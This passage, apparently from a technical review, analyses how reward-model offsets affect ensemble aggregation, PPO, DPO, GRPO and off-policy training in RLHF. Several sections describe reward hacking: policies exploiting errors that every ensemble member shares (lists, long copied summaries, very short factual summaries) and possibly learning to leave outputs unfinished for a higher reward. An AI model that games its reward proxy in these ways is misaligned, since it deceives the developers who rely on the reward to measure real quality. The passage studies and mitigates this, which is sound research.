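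(1/M) Σ [rₘ(x, y) + cₘ(x)] = (1/M) Σ rₘ(x, y) + (1/M) Σ cₘ(x).

The last term is the same for every response to x, so the mean ranks the responses as it would without offsets. The median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation (SD) are guaranteed to keep their rankings only if every model has the same offset.

In this example, three models score two responses to the same prompt. The last two rows repeat the scores, with model 1's lowered by 5.

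| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −1.50 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| A, model 1 lowered | −4.0 | 0.8 | −1.5 | −1.57 | −1.50 | −4.00 | −3.53 |
| B, model 1 lowered | −4.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.37 | 0.20 | −4.60 | −3.65 |

At first, the median is higher for A, while the minimum and the mean minus SD are higher for B. Lowering model 1's scores reverses all three comparisons. The mean is 0.2 higher for B both before and after the change, and model 1 still scores A 0.6 higher than B.

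After the shift, the minimum always comes from model 1, so the other two models no longer affect the choice. The median is now the lower of the scores from models 2 and 3. In an ensemble of five models with widely separated offsets, the median would always be the score from the model with the middle offset.

The mean minus SD also comes to depend mostly on one model. If the offsets have mean c̄ and standard deviation s_c, and s_c is much larger than the other differences between the models, this aggregator ranks responses almost as if it gave model m the weight

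(1/M) × [1 − (cₘ − c̄)/s_c].

If model 1's scores were lowered by much more than 5, the aggregator would give model 1 about 80 percent of the weight and the other two models about 10 percent each, only because model 1's scores were the lowest.

### The choice of zero affects cautious aggregators

If the pair-sum penalty centered this pair perfectly in every model, A would score 0.3, 0.25 and −0.85, and B would score −0.3, −0.25 and 0.85. Lowering a model's raw scores would no longer matter. B would rank higher by the minimum and by the mean minus SD, and A would rank higher by the median.

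Engineers could also remove the offsets by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt. That doesn't always lead to the same choice:

| What each model scores as zero | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of A and B | B | A | B | B |
| Response B | B | A | B | B |
| Response A | B | A | A | A |

If A is the reference, every model scores it at exactly zero, so its score does not vary across the ensemble. B then scores −0.6, −0.5 and 1.7. Its minimum is −0.6 and its mean minus SD is −0.86, so both aggregators rank A above B. The ranking reverses if B is the reference.

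Cautious aggregators therefore favor whatever response defines zero. That makes sense if developers have good reason to trust the reference, for example because it is a carefully checked demonstration, but a poor reference gets the same advantage. Centering gives the ensemble's minimum score a definite meaning, the smallest lead over the reference that any of the models predicts, but developers still have to choose the reference.

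### When offsets look like uncertainty

Cautious aggregators treat a wide spread of scores as a sign of uncertainty about a response, but differences in offsets also widen the spread. Suppose three models have identical margins for every pair, but one scores everything 5 points lower. Their scores for any response have a standard deviation of 2.36, even though their preferences are identical. Subtracting 2.36 from the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which one best-of-n selects, but anyone who used the spread to find uncertain prompts would mistake the offset for uncertainty.

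Offsets can also hide real disagreement. Let s_e be the standard deviation of the models' errors on one response. If errors and offsets are independent, the spread of scores in a large ensemble is

√(s_c² + s_e²).

Suppose two responses have the same mean score, but s_e is 0.2 for one and 1.0 for the other. Without offsets, the mean minus SD is 0.8 higher for the more certain response. If s_c is 2.4, about the spread that Huang and colleagues found between the mean scores of four training runs, the two standard deviations become 2.41 and 2.60, and the lead shrinks to 0.19.

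Subtracting the variance instead of the standard deviation avoids this problem in a large ensemble, because s_c² is the same for both responses and cancels. In a small ensemble, chance correlations between offsets and errors can hide the real difference between the two variances. With five models and the numbers above, these correlations would typically change the difference by about 2 in either direction, while the real difference averages less than 1.

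A safer approach is to measure how much the models' margins or preference probabilities differ, since offsets cannot affect either. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used the variance of the predicted probability that people prefer one summary to another. In the worked example, the three models give A a 65, 62 and 15 percent chance of beating B, both before and after the shift to model 1.

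Even this measure predicted errors only weakly. Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble on labels sampled from another reward model's predictions, so they knew the correct probabilities. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. They also used the ensemble to select the 4,096 comparisons to train on, and this worked no better than random selection. They suspected that the models were too similar because all of them had started from the same pretrained language model.

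Offsets don't explain all the disagreement in raw scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward heads on a single 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It reports that the heads gave different scores to the same response, and that the difference between two responses' scores also varied substantially from head to head. If the heads had differed only in their offsets, that difference would have been the same for every head.

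A single reward model can also predict uncertainty directly, by giving each response a mean reward and a variance. However, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that pairwise preferences don't determine these numbers. If the rewards for A and B are independent draws from normal distributions, the probability that A's is higher depends only on

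(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²).

This ratio stays the same if we add a constant to both means or double all the means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels for individual responses and prove that these labels are enough to determine the means and variances. Their variances are meant to represent disagreement among people, whereas an ensemble's spread represents disagreement among trained models.

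### Ensembles with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned each language model into five reward models, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest size, XL, had 3 billion parameters.

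They built two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* have different pretraining seeds. The members of a *fine-tune ensemble* share a pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds.

On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 XL models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more when picking the best of 64 summaries of the same post. Two models picked the same summary 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, and only 26 percent if they did not. Offsets cannot cause this disagreement, because each model picks by comparing its own scores for a single prompt.

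The models also gave inflated scores to the summaries they selected. Ordinary summaries scored 0.67 on average. The summary that an XL model selected from 64 averaged 2.88 under that model, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining seeds. The improvement over an ordinary summary was therefore only about three-quarters as large under models with different seeds as under the model that selected it.

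To compare the ensembles, the team used a larger T5 reward model as a judge. A response won if the judge scored it above an ordinary sample from the fine-tuned policy for the same prompt. These are the win rates for XL models, with 64 samples per prompt for Reddit summaries (the TL;DR data set) and 32 for the chat assistant:

| Aggregator | Summaries, fine-tune ensemble | Summaries, pretrain ensemble | Assistant, fine-tune ensemble | Assistant, pretrain ensemble |
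|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus SD | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Single XL models had an average win rate of 85.3 percent on summaries and 77.9 percent on assistant replies. Every ensemble did better, and pretrain ensembles did better than fine-tune ensembles. The mean had the highest win rate in all four columns. Cautious aggregators had a small advantage only with some of the smaller models. In pretrain ensembles of the smallest models, for example, the mean minus SD won 73.1 percent of the time on summaries, compared with 72.1 percent for the mean.

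Ensembles also helped with PPO. At the weakest KL penalty, the judge's scores for summarization policies trained with XL reward models averaged 1.73 with a single reward model, 2.21 with the median of a fine-tune ensemble and 2.43 with the median of a pretrain ensemble.

The smallest reward models showed clear reward hacking. When the team lowered the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01, the judge's average score fell from −0.46 to −1.78 for policies trained with single models. The drop was smaller for policies trained with the median of a pretrain ensemble, from −0.32 to −0.87.

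We can't credit any of these gains to centering, because the single reward models and the ensemble members were all trained with the same penalty, η = 0.01, and the paper reports no run without it. The best-of-n results suggest that much of the benefit doesn't need a common zero, since the mean did best and prompt offsets don't affect which response it selects. The penalty could have helped the mean only by changing the score margins between responses.

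Centering could matter more for the other three aggregators. The pretrain ensemble reached 88.3 percent on summaries, compared with 85.3 percent for a single model. If one model's low offset had decided the minimum on most prompts, the two should have scored about the same, so any remaining offsets weren't large enough to remove the benefit of having several models. To know whether the penalty kept the offsets small, we would need the same ensembles trained without it.

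### Errors that every model shares

Centering reward models at zero can't help when they all make the same mistake. After PPO with the mean score of a pretrain ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies contained lists, compared with roughly 8 percent of replies in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Policies trained with individual members of the ensemble mostly developed the same patterns, so averaging the members' scores couldn't remove them.

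Eisenstein and colleagues' factuality models show the same problem, although pointwise labels had already given them a common zero. Policies trained with them produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, whether the reward came from one model or an ensemble. Ensembles brought only small gains there, and the team suggests this is because all the models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very little.

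### An ensemble without a centering step

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) combines reward models but does not describe centering or standardizing their scores. The five models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, but with different starting weights in the head and a different data order. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels in place of human judges, and in some experiments the team flipped 25 percent of these labels to imitate human disagreement.

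They compared three ways of combining the ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. With flipped labels and best-of-n on up to 12,500 samples, responses chosen by the mean eventually got worse, as scored by the 7-billion-parameter model, while those chosen by the minimum or the variance penalty did not. But the final differences were small. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the mean beat the single models on 57.8 percent of prompts, the minimum on 58.3 percent and the variance penalty on 58.2 percent.

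The differences were larger with PPO. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and flipped labels, the variance penalty had a win rate of 63.1 percent against single models, compared with 56.2 percent for the mean. For the 44-million-parameter models, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimization with either cautious aggregator. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which limited the policy's performance.

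These results suggest that cautious aggregators can work without explicit centering. If one member's offset had dominated the minimum, taking the minimum would have had little advantage over using a single model. The members' offsets may have been similar because they all started from the same pretrained model, but the spread between Huang and colleagues' runs shows that this isn't guaranteed.

The offsets matter more when λ is larger. In the worked example, lowering model 1 by 5 changes the choice under the variance penalty only if λ is above about 0.14. Coste and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for best-of-n, which would change the choice, but the 0.1 they used in a PPO experiment would be too small to do so.

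In that experiment, with flipped labels, the variance between members' scores grew during PPO to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but only to about 1.2 times with the variance penalty. The reward models were frozen, so their offsets for any given prompt stayed the same, and the growth had to come from changes in the responses. The starting value may include variance from offsets, in which case disagreement about the responses themselves grew by a larger factor than these figures.

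### Why standardizing the scores may not be enough

Engineers often put different rewards on one scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as Christiano and colleagues did with their ensemble. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an image-generation system that standardizes three rewards over each training batch so that the one with the largest scale doesn't dominate.

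Standardizing over many prompts removes each model's global offset but leaves its offsets on individual prompts. Suppose one model has offsets of 3 on prompt P and −3 on prompt Q, while another has −3 on P and 3 on Q. Both average zero and have the same spread. If the models' margins between responses are small compared with these offsets, the minimum score still comes from the second model on P and from the first on Q, so only one model affects the choice on each prompt.

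Prompt offsets also distort the scale because they increase the standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the margins within each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that 34 to 64 percent of the variance is between prompts. After standardization, a model at the low end of that range would have a typical within-prompt spread of 0.81, and one at the high end would have 0.60. Averaging the two would give the first model's preferences about 35 percent more influence, even though both models' scores have an overall standard deviation of 1.

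*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses when evaluators disagree, standardizes each reward model's scores separately for each prompt. Each model's average score over the candidates becomes zero, which removes prompt offsets. Standardizing requires scoring all the candidates before choosing one, but best-of-n already does this.

However, dividing by a separate standard deviation for every prompt removes information about the size of each model's margin. With two candidates and one score for each, every model's standardized scores are 0.71 and −0.71 regardless of its margin, so averaging them is equivalent to a majority vote. In the worked example, A gets 0.71 from models 1 and 2 and −0.71 from model 3, so the mean now picks A instead of B.

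That discards information from the preference data. Model 3's margin of 1.7 predicts that 85 percent of people prefer B, while model 2's margin of 0.5 predicts that only 62 percent prefer A. With more candidates, the scores no longer reduce to votes, but the division still gives small differences on one prompt the same overall spread as large differences on another. When all the members learned from comparisons and have similar scales, engineers could subtract the prompt average without dividing, which would remove the offsets and keep the margins.

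### Do large ensembles need a common zero?

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence result for ensembles that use the mean. It treats the reward models as independent draws from the same distribution, such as separate runs of one training recipe. Let R_n be the mean of n such models and r̄ the average over the whole distribution. Under the KL-regularized objective, the true reward earned by the policy optimal for R_n approaches that of the policy optimal for r̄ as n grows.

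If r̄ equals the true reward r\*, the ensemble's policy approaches the best possible policy, and the bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But adding models does not remove an error from r̄ if all the models share it. This is consistent with the shared error patterns that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

Taken literally, the condition r̄ = r\* requires the models' prompt offsets to average to the true reward's offset. Comparison data give no reason to expect this. The theorem assumes a common zero but provides no method for finding one.

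The proof shows that this part of the assumption is unnecessary. For two reward models r and s, let w_r and w_s be the factors by which their optimal policies change the probability of each response. With W as an upper bound on these factors and β as the KL coefficient, Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach an inequality equivalent to

SD(w_r − w_s) ≤ (W/β) × SD(r − s),

where the standard deviations are over the starting model's responses to one prompt. They then replace SD(r − s) with the root mean square of r − s. Adding C(x) to one of the models changes the root mean square but not the standard deviation. If we stop before that replacement, the same convergence holds whenever r̄ = r\* + C(x), for any C(x).

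The extra step also makes the bound looser than it needs to be. Suppose the models' offsets differ from the true one with a standard deviation of 2.4, and their errors on individual responses have a standard deviation of 1. The root mean square error is then 2.6, when it would be 1 without the offset differences. Since the bound shrinks with 1/√n, guaranteeing the same accuracy would take almost seven times as many models, even though the offsets have no effect on the optimal policy. The theorem doesn't cover the median, the minimum or the mean minus SD, for which differences in offsets do matter.

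Even when an ensemble averages its scores, offsets are sure to preserve the ranking of responses only if each model's offset is the same for every response to a prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe data in which this condition fails. People might compare answers that used a web search only with each other, and answers written from memory only with each other. Adding 3 to the score of every answer that used a search would then leave all the comparison losses unchanged. If one model in an ensemble of three had this offset, the mean score of those answers would rise by 1 point relative to the others, which could change the best-of-n choice.

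Subtracting one constant per prompt can't correct this, because the two groups answer the same prompt. The pair-sum penalty would pull the average score of each compared pair toward zero in both groups. That would reduce the arbitrary 3 points, but also any real advantage that answers based on a search had over answers from memory. To measure that advantage, developers need people to compare answers across the two groups or rate them individually.

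## Does the zero point change the result of KL-regularized training?

Adding an offset to a reward model's scores doesn't change which policy is best under the KL-regularized objective. But it can change the training updates, and real training runs usually stop before they reach the best policy.

### The best policy stays the same

Lambert derives the best policy step by step. For one prompt x, the objective is the average of the following quantity over the policy's own responses:

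r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

Now define a policy π\* that reweights the reference policy's responses according to their scores:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),
Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the first line for r(x, y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

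β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π\*(·|x) ).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

Adding C(x) to every score multiplies each exp(r/β) by exp(C(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the factors cancel and π\* stays the same. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and score 1 and 0, with β = 1, the best policy gives the better response a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.731. If the scores are 11 and 10, the probability is e¹¹/(e¹¹ + e¹⁰), which is again 0.731. The scale of the scores does affect π\*, and doubling them to 2 and 0 raises the probability to 0.881, just as halving β would.

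A real network can't set the probability of every response freely, so it may be unable to represent π\*. Offsets still don't change the best policy it can represent. Every policy's probabilities sum to 1, so an offset adds C(x) to the objective for every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. A prompt offset also can't make the policy favor one topic over another, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. All this assumes that the scores enter the objective as they are, without the clipping, transforms or fixed penalties that can make the zero point matter.

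### The same average gradient, with more noise

Training can't compute the objective over all possible responses, so it estimates the gradient from a sample. In the simplest method, each estimate is a response's score multiplied by ∇ log π(y|x), the direction that makes that response more likely. An offset adds C(x) · ∇ log π(y|x) to the estimate. On average over the policy's own responses, this addition is zero, because

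Σ_y π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The policy can't make every response more likely at once, so equal pushes toward all of them cancel on average, although each sample still contains its own push.

A policy with two responses shows how large the effect can be. Let the probability of response A be σ(θ), where θ, a single logit, is the policy's only parameter. At θ = 0, A and B are equally likely. Raising θ increases the log probability of A at a rate of 0.5 and decreases that of B at the same rate. If A scores 0.5 and B scores −0.5, the gradient estimates are as follows:

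| Sampled response | Change in log probability as θ rises | Estimate | Estimate with 10 added to both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.25 | −4.75 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With centered scores, a single sample gives the exact gradient. The offset doesn't change the mean of the estimates, but it raises their standard deviation to 5. It would then take 400 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.25, the size of the gradient.

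Each training step follows a single estimate rather than the average of the estimates. With a step size of 1, the centered scores move A's probability from 0.50 to 0.56 whichever response the policy samples. With the offset, sampling A moves it to 0.995 and sampling B moves it to 0.009. After a step that samples B, the policy almost never samples A, so it has little chance to learn that A is better. A smaller step size would make this less likely but would also slow learning.

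A mean score of exactly zero doesn't always minimize noise. If the policy picks A 90 percent of the time, and A scores 1 while the alternative scores 0, the gradient estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03. Subtracting the policy's average score of 0.9 raises it to 0.24. Adding 10 to both original scores raises it to 3.03, so removing a large offset matters much more than centering the scores exactly.

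### Why PPO's updates change

PPO reduces this noise by subtracting the value function's forecast from the reward, which gives the *advantage*. If the forecast already includes the offset, the advantage doesn't change. But the value function is a network that is still learning, so its forecast may not include the offset yet.

Wu and colleagues call two reward models equivalent if their scores differ only by an offset δ(x) that depends only on the prompt. They call an algorithm invariant if equivalent reward models produce identical updates from the same prompts and responses. Their Theorem 2 shows that PPO isn't invariant if the value function starts from the same weights with both reward models.

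The proof is simplest for a one-token response, where the advantage is r(x, y) − V(x). Adding δ(x) to r leaves the advantage unchanged only if V also rises by δ(x). But the value function starts out the same with or without the shift, so the advantage is initially higher by δ(x).

Longer responses add a complication. The reward model's score arrives at the last token, and PPO usually spreads it over earlier tokens with a method called *generalized advantage estimation*. Two settings between 0 and 1, γ and λ, control how quickly the credit fades. Before the value function adapts, an offset of δ raises the advantage of a token k steps before the end by

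(γλ)ᵏ · δ.

With the common settings γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, an offset of 4.8 adds 4.8 to the advantage of the last token but only 0.37 to that of a token 50 steps earlier. Besides adding noise, this can bias early training toward shorter responses. If the policy could either end its response now or write 50 more tokens, the offset would add 4.8 to the advantage of ending and 0.37 to that of continuing. A negative offset would favor longer responses. Wu and colleagues don't discuss this bias, but it follows from their formula. The bias disappears if λ = 1, because every token's advantage then rises by the same amount.

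PPO's clipping limits how far an offset can push the policy on one batch. Lambert explains that PPO stops raising a response's probability once it exceeds its old value by a set fraction, often 20 percent, and stops lowering it at a similar limit. In the two-response example, suppose the value function predicts zero and the batch contains only response B. PPO lowers B's probability until it falls below 0.4 if the scores are centered, but raises it until it exceeds 0.6 if 10 is added to them. The offset reverses the direction of the update, but the update can't make the policy nearly certain of B unless a single gradient step overshoots the limit.

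### What the value function has to learn

The offset δ(x) affects PPO only until the value function adjusts to it. If the value predictions rise by δ(x) at every token (with γ = 1), all the advantages are the same as they would be without the offset.

A mean score near zero helps because a newly initialized value head typically forecasts values near zero. If the starting policy's responses average zero, the forecasts are right on average from the first batch. A shift like InstructGPT's gets close to this if the policy's responses score about as high as the demonstrations. If the average score is 4.8, nearly every response at first scores above its forecast, and PPO pushes toward making both good and bad responses more likely.

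The delay can be long. Lambert's example code includes an optional limit on how far a forecast can move on one batch, typically 0.2. At that rate, a forecast needs about 24 batches to rise from 0 to 4.8, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

Two common choices make a global offset less harmful. The first is to standardize the advantages across each batch, which Lambert's PPO code can do. Subtracting the batch mean removes the offset from the policy update if every token's advantage contains the full offset, as it does with λ = 1, and the mean covers only the response tokens. The second is to start the value function as a copy of the reward model. The value function's forecasts then contain the same offset at the end of a response, although the reward model's outputs at earlier tokens are untrained.

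Shifting all rewards by the same constant doesn't remove differences in average reward between prompts, so the value function still has to learn them. Suppose responses to prompt A average 4 and responses to prompt B average −4, so the overall mean is already zero. If the value function predicts zero for both, almost every response to A gets a positive advantage and almost every response to B gets a negative one. Standardizing the advantages across the batch doesn't help, because A's average is still above the mean and B's is still below it. Dividing by the standard deviation also shrinks the differences between responses to the same prompt, as it does in an ensemble.

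The value function can learn prompt offsets because the prompt is part of its input. But it may have to predict them for prompts it wasn't trained on, and any error in a prompt's predicted offset affects the advantage of every response to that prompt.

### Updates based on score differences

Wu and colleagues propose an algorithm that needs no value function, *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (P3O). It samples two responses to each prompt and, before clipping and corrections for older samples, uses the update

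½ · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] · ∇ log[ π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) ].

The prompt offset cancels in the first bracket. In the two-response example, a pair of A and B gives an estimate of 0.5, and a pair of identical responses gives zero. The two kinds of pair are equally common, so the average is 0.25, as before. Adding 10 to the scores changes none of the estimates.

The theorem also covers Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a value function. DPO uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

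r(x, y) = β log[ π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to x, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, and DPO can train the policy's log ratios as if they were rewards. This effectively sets a particular zero for each prompt. Under the best policy, the responses that scored 1 and 0 have log ratios of 0.38 and −0.62, which are still 1 apart.

Ordinary DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no reward offset to affect training. Wu and colleagues also tested an online version, in which a reward model labels fresh pairs of responses. The model picks the first response as the winner with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), so the offset cancels too.

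The P3O experiments don't show how much invariance to the offset helps. They compared P3O, PPO and online DPO on Reddit summaries and an assistant task, using policies of 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred P3O's replies to PPO's 57.0 percent of the time. But P3O also drops the value function and updates whole responses instead of single tokens, and either change could account for the gain. Online DPO is just as invariant as P3O, yet GPT-4 preferred its replies to P3O's only 45.4 percent of the time. Differences unrelated to the offset can therefore produce a gap almost as large as the one between P3O and PPO.

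The global offset was also fairly small in these experiments. The starting model's replies scored −1.2 on average, much closer to zero than Huang and colleagues' 4.8. A direct test would be to run PPO twice with the same reward model and starting weights, adding a constant to the scores in one run. Wu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Several responses to one prompt

RLOO and *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) cancel the offset in the same way. RLOO compares each response's score with the average of the others, and with two responses per prompt it gives the same update as P3O without clipping. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which also removes the scale of the scores. Every score in the group contains the same C(x), so both algorithms remove global and prompt offsets exactly. Developers who use either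 one don't need to center the reward model for the policy update, but they do have to sample several responses to every prompt.

### When another policy wrote the responses

The average effect of an offset is zero only if the responses come from the policy being trained. In practice they often don't, because large training systems generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. The copy of the policy that generates responses, called the *sampler*, may use lower numerical precision or weights that are several updates old. Researchers call training on such responses *off-policy*.

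The two-response policy shows what can go wrong. The current policy still gives both responses a probability of 0.5, but now an outdated sampler produces the worse response, B, 60 percent of the time. With scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the gradient estimate is still 0.25 every time. With 10 added, the average is

0.4 × 5.25 + 0.6 × (−4.75) = −0.75.

Training now moves toward the worse response on average, and taking more samples won't help. If the sampler produced A more often instead, the average would be 1.25, five times the correct value.

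*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls this extra push *drift*. It depends on the rewards only through their mean, so it carries no information about which responses were better. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) shows that the drift at each token is a step along the gradient of the KL divergence between the sampler and the policy. A positive mean reward pulls the policy toward the sampler, and a negative one pushes it away. Because the sampler regularly receives the policy's new weights, errors can build up from one update to the next.

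One of Marek and Ryabinin's experiments comes close to isolating the effect of the offset. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a number puzzle, and slightly altered the sampler's weights to create a mismatch. Training was least stable when correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0, and most stable with the group's mean reward subtracted. Without the mismatch, this subtraction would leave the expected gradient unchanged except for a constant factor close to 1. The rewards came from checking answers, not from a reward model, but an offset in a reward model's scores would enter the update in the same way.

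Subtracting the group mean reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because a partly written response can still have a negative expected advantage if it already contains a mistake, or a positive one if it is on the way to a correct answer. Marek and Ryabinin therefore subtract a different quantity, the average of ∇ log π under the sampler, computed separately at each token. They call this *score centering*, but "score" here is the statistical term for ∇ log π, not a reward model's score. In the example where the sampler prefers B, score centering makes the average estimate 0.24 with or without the extra 10.

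Removing the drift doesn't solve every off-policy problem. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown for 40 steps. With a low-precision sampler, score centering reached 46.5 percent accuracy, the same as training with no mismatch between the sampler and the policy. When the sampler kept its initial weights, score centering reached 12.2 percent. Adding *importance sampling*, which weights each token by the ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the sampler, raised accuracy to 32.0 percent.

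Off-policy training can move a policy away from the optimum even after the policy has reached it. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study updates that include the KL penalty and subtract a baseline for each prompt. They prove that, without importance weights for whole responses, the best policy can remain a stationary point only if the baseline equals β log Z(x) at that policy.

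In the example with scores of 1 and 0, that value is 0.62. At the best policy, each response's score minus its KL penalty is also 0.62, so every advantage is zero and the updates stop, whatever mix of responses the sampler produces. If the scores were 10 higher and the baseline stayed at 0.62, every advantage would be 10. If the sampler then produced both responses equally often, the average update would push A's logit down by 2.31, away from the best policy. A baseline equal to the group's mean penalized reward avoids this because it rises by 10 along with the scores.

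Some researchers choose the level deliberately. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) use the advantage r − V, where V is a tunable number. A lower V puts more weight on learning from high-reward responses, and a higher V puts more on avoiding low-reward ones. They prove that the policy improves if V is no higher than the expected reward. Adding 1 to every reward has the same effect as lowering V by 1, so an unnoticed offset in the reward model would effectively change V.

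## Where does the zero point change what a model learns?

Under the KL-regularized objective, adding an offset to the scores leaves the best policy unchanged because every response to a prompt gains the same amount. Responses no longer gain the same amount if the training code replaces some scores with a fixed number, applies a nonlinear function to them, compares them with a threshold, or awards them at every token. The offset then changes the objective itself, and algorithms such as RLOO can't remove it by subtracting a group average.

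### A fixed penalty for unfinished responses

Huang and colleagues sampled 53 tokens for every summary and discarded whatever followed the first end marker. If a summary had no end marker, their PPO code set its score to −1. They needed a fixed value because the reward model's outputs at tokens other than the end marker are untrained. The rule also encourages the policy to finish within 53 tokens.

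The zero point determines whether a score of −1 for an unfinished response is a penalty. If finished responses average 4, an unfinished one scores 5 points lower, but if they average −4, it scores 3 points higher. The KL penalty does little to limit the policy's shift toward higher-scoring responses. A reward advantage of g multiplies a response's odds under the best policy by e^(g/β), so with the team's β of 0.05, an advantage of only 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

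Some of the published scores fall below −1, where leaving out the end marker would raise the reward to −1. For the post about a troubled relationship, leaving it out would have raised the reward by 2.42 for the fine-tuned model's summary and by 0.66 for the human-written one. The pretrained model's reply broke off mid-sentence and scored −6.72, which the rule would raise to −1, above the human-written summary's score. The PPO-trained summary scored well above −1, so a policy that writes summaries that good gets a higher reward for finishing them. But a policy that starts with low scores might learn to leave its summaries unfinished before it becomes that good.

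Shifting scores so that human-written summaries average zero makes −1 a mild penalty, on average, for an unfinished summary. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's mean score is 4.8 before the shift, so an unfinished summary would score 5.8 points below the mean instead of 1. Engineers who add a shift to existing code should therefore check the penalty too. Even after the shift, −1 isn't a penalty on every prompt. If a prompt offset lowers the average for one post to −3, an ordinary finished summary of that post scores 2 points less than an unfinished one. Engineers could cancel both offsets by scoring unfinished responses a fixed amount below the average finished response to the same prompt.

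Huang and colleagues' policies did learn to end their summaries. But the team had already shifted its reward models and reports no run with a different zero point, so we don't know how often this problem occurs in practice.

### Caps and curves

Some developers reshape scores before reinforcement learning to limit reward hacking. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that rewards should rise quickly at first and then level off toward an upper limit. In one experiment, they capped the reward at 5. Their preferred method uses the sigmoid, or logistic function, σ. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use log σ instead.

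An offset can push scores onto a flat part of any of these transforms. The table shows how much more reward the better of two responses receives, when its raw score is always one point higher:

| Raw scores | Capped at 5 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 and −4 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.380 |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With the sigmoid and β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the better response's odds by about 10 if the scores are 0 and 1, but by only 1.04 if they are 5 and 6. An offset of 1.8 in either direction is enough to halve the sigmoid's slope. The log-sigmoid flattens only on the positive side and is almost a straight line on the negative side, so with a large negative offset the transform barely changes the differences between scores.

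Subtracting the same constant from every score can keep most scores off the flat parts of the reward curve if prompt offsets are small. Suppose raw scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.9. A cap of 5 would give the same reward to the top 46 percent of responses. After shifting the mean to zero, the cap would affect only 0.4 percent. But if some prompts have offsets of several points, their responses will still get nearly equal rewards, whatever constant engineers subtract.

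Wang, Nagpal and colleagues chose the log-sigmoid to give less credit for improving responses that are already good. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent of the time. With raw scores and a KL coefficient of 1, the best policy multiplies the second response's odds relative to the first by 10. With the log-sigmoid of each response's lead over the reference, it multiplies them by 1.01. An offset that lowered both leads by 5 points would raise that factor to 2.2.

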